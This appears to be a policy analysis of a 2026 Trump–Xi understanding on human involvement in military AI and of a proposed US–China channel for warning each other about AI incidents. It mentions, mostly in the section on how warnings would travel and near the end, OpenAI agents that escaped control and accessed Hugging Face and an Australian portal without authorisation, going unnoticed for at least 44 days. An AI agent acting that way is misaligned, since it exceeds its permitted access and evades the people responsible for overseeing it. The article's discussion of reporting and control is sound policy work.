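Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions he gave of it, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

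The second version is much looser, since a commander could approve an operation and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. The American government hasn't explained whether someone must confirm each attack or only the whole operation, a question Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises. The looser reading seems more likely. On 30 September the American defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That same week in Geneva, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

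China's account doesn't confirm either version. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
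| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement | "Artificial intelligence", while respecting the American term |
| Next round of talks | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The two countries will establish one | The two countries will establish one |
| AI in war | A human takes part in any major operation | AI in general stays under human control |
| Worldwide rules | Opposed to "globalist regulation" | The UN should have a central role |

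Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. A leader who believes that has a strong reason to race, even if he also supports guardrails. Trump also said that both countries wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together, as long as it didn't destroy trillions of dollars in value.

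VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The channel's details were also still unsettled when the leaders met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It isn't clear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

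### How a warning would reach the other government

Before Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped agent, a company has to notice the agent and tell the government, and officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The channel only makes the warning travel faster from Washington to Beijing. If the Australian portal had been Chinese, and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington, the warning would have reached Beijing 84 days late even over an instant connection.

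Nobody has announced which incidents would count. Triolo suggests a fairly low threshold, under which an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian break-in probably wouldn't have met Chan's threshold, and it wouldn't have met Triolo's either, because Australia isn't part of the arrangement. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but require each government to admit to embarrassing failures more often. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

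Someone also has to receive each alert and understand it. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and order a response, support from the leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". Neither government has named such an agency for this channel.

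Two papers propose designs for the channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular, narrowly focused meetings modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that officials use routinely, so that it still works in an emergency. It would cover malfunctions, theft and loss of control, but leave clearly hostile acts by a government to other channels.

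In the first hours, however, nobody may know whether an attack is a malfunction or a hostile act. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A warning would help only if the other side believed it. Suppose Beijing detects an AI attack coming from American computers and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is deliberate. Washington would send a warning in 90% of accidents, but might also send a false one in a fraction f of deliberate attacks. After a warning, the chance that the attack is deliberate is

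0.5f ÷ (0.5f + 0.5 × 0.9) = f ÷ (f + 0.9).

The warning lowers Beijing's suspicion from 50% to 10% if Beijing puts f at 0.1, but has no effect if it puts f at 0.9. Routine use could lower Beijing's estimate of f, especially if Chinese engineers had checked earlier warnings and found them accurate.

But a trusted channel makes silence more alarming. With f at 0.1, hearing nothing would raise Beijing's suspicion to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. Yet Washington might be silent only because the company hadn't noticed what its agent was doing, as OpenAI hadn't for at least 44 days in the Australian case. Beijing would be wrong to assume that Washington reports 90% of accidents when American companies miss so many. Rules that made companies detect and report incidents quickly would therefore make the channel faster and safer.

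The transparency-security trade-off applies to warnings too. Describing how an agent behaved might show a rival what the model can do or which systems it can defeat. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect such information.

### A first habit, or as much as rivalry allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to keep competing. He still thinks dialogue could build some confidence. Sisson is more hopeful, and told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more cooperation.

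The record so far fits McGuire's view better. Leaders agreed on the nuclear understanding in 2024, but the dialogue lapsed when the American government changed. The 2026 agreements don't require either country to stop building anything, and the chip dispute got worse during the same weeks. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes two growing blocs, with 26 signatories in an American-led group on AI supply chains and 37 members in a Chinese-led organisation on AI cooperation. But their membership overlaps, and Australia and Singapore kept their own AI talks with Beijing going after signing the American declaration.

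On the other hand, an alert channel can work while the rivalry continues, as long as both governments would rather make an awkward call than start a war by mistake, and they probably would. Small steps like this build trust only if each one reveals something about the other side. Signing up for the channel reveals very little, so trust would depend more on whether a government used it to report a failure at a company in its own country.

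American officials may find that hard. Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He may have meant only deliberate attacks, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were OpenAI's. If a similar agent got into a Chinese system, American officials would have to tell Beijing that an American model was responsible, perhaps before anyone in China had noticed.
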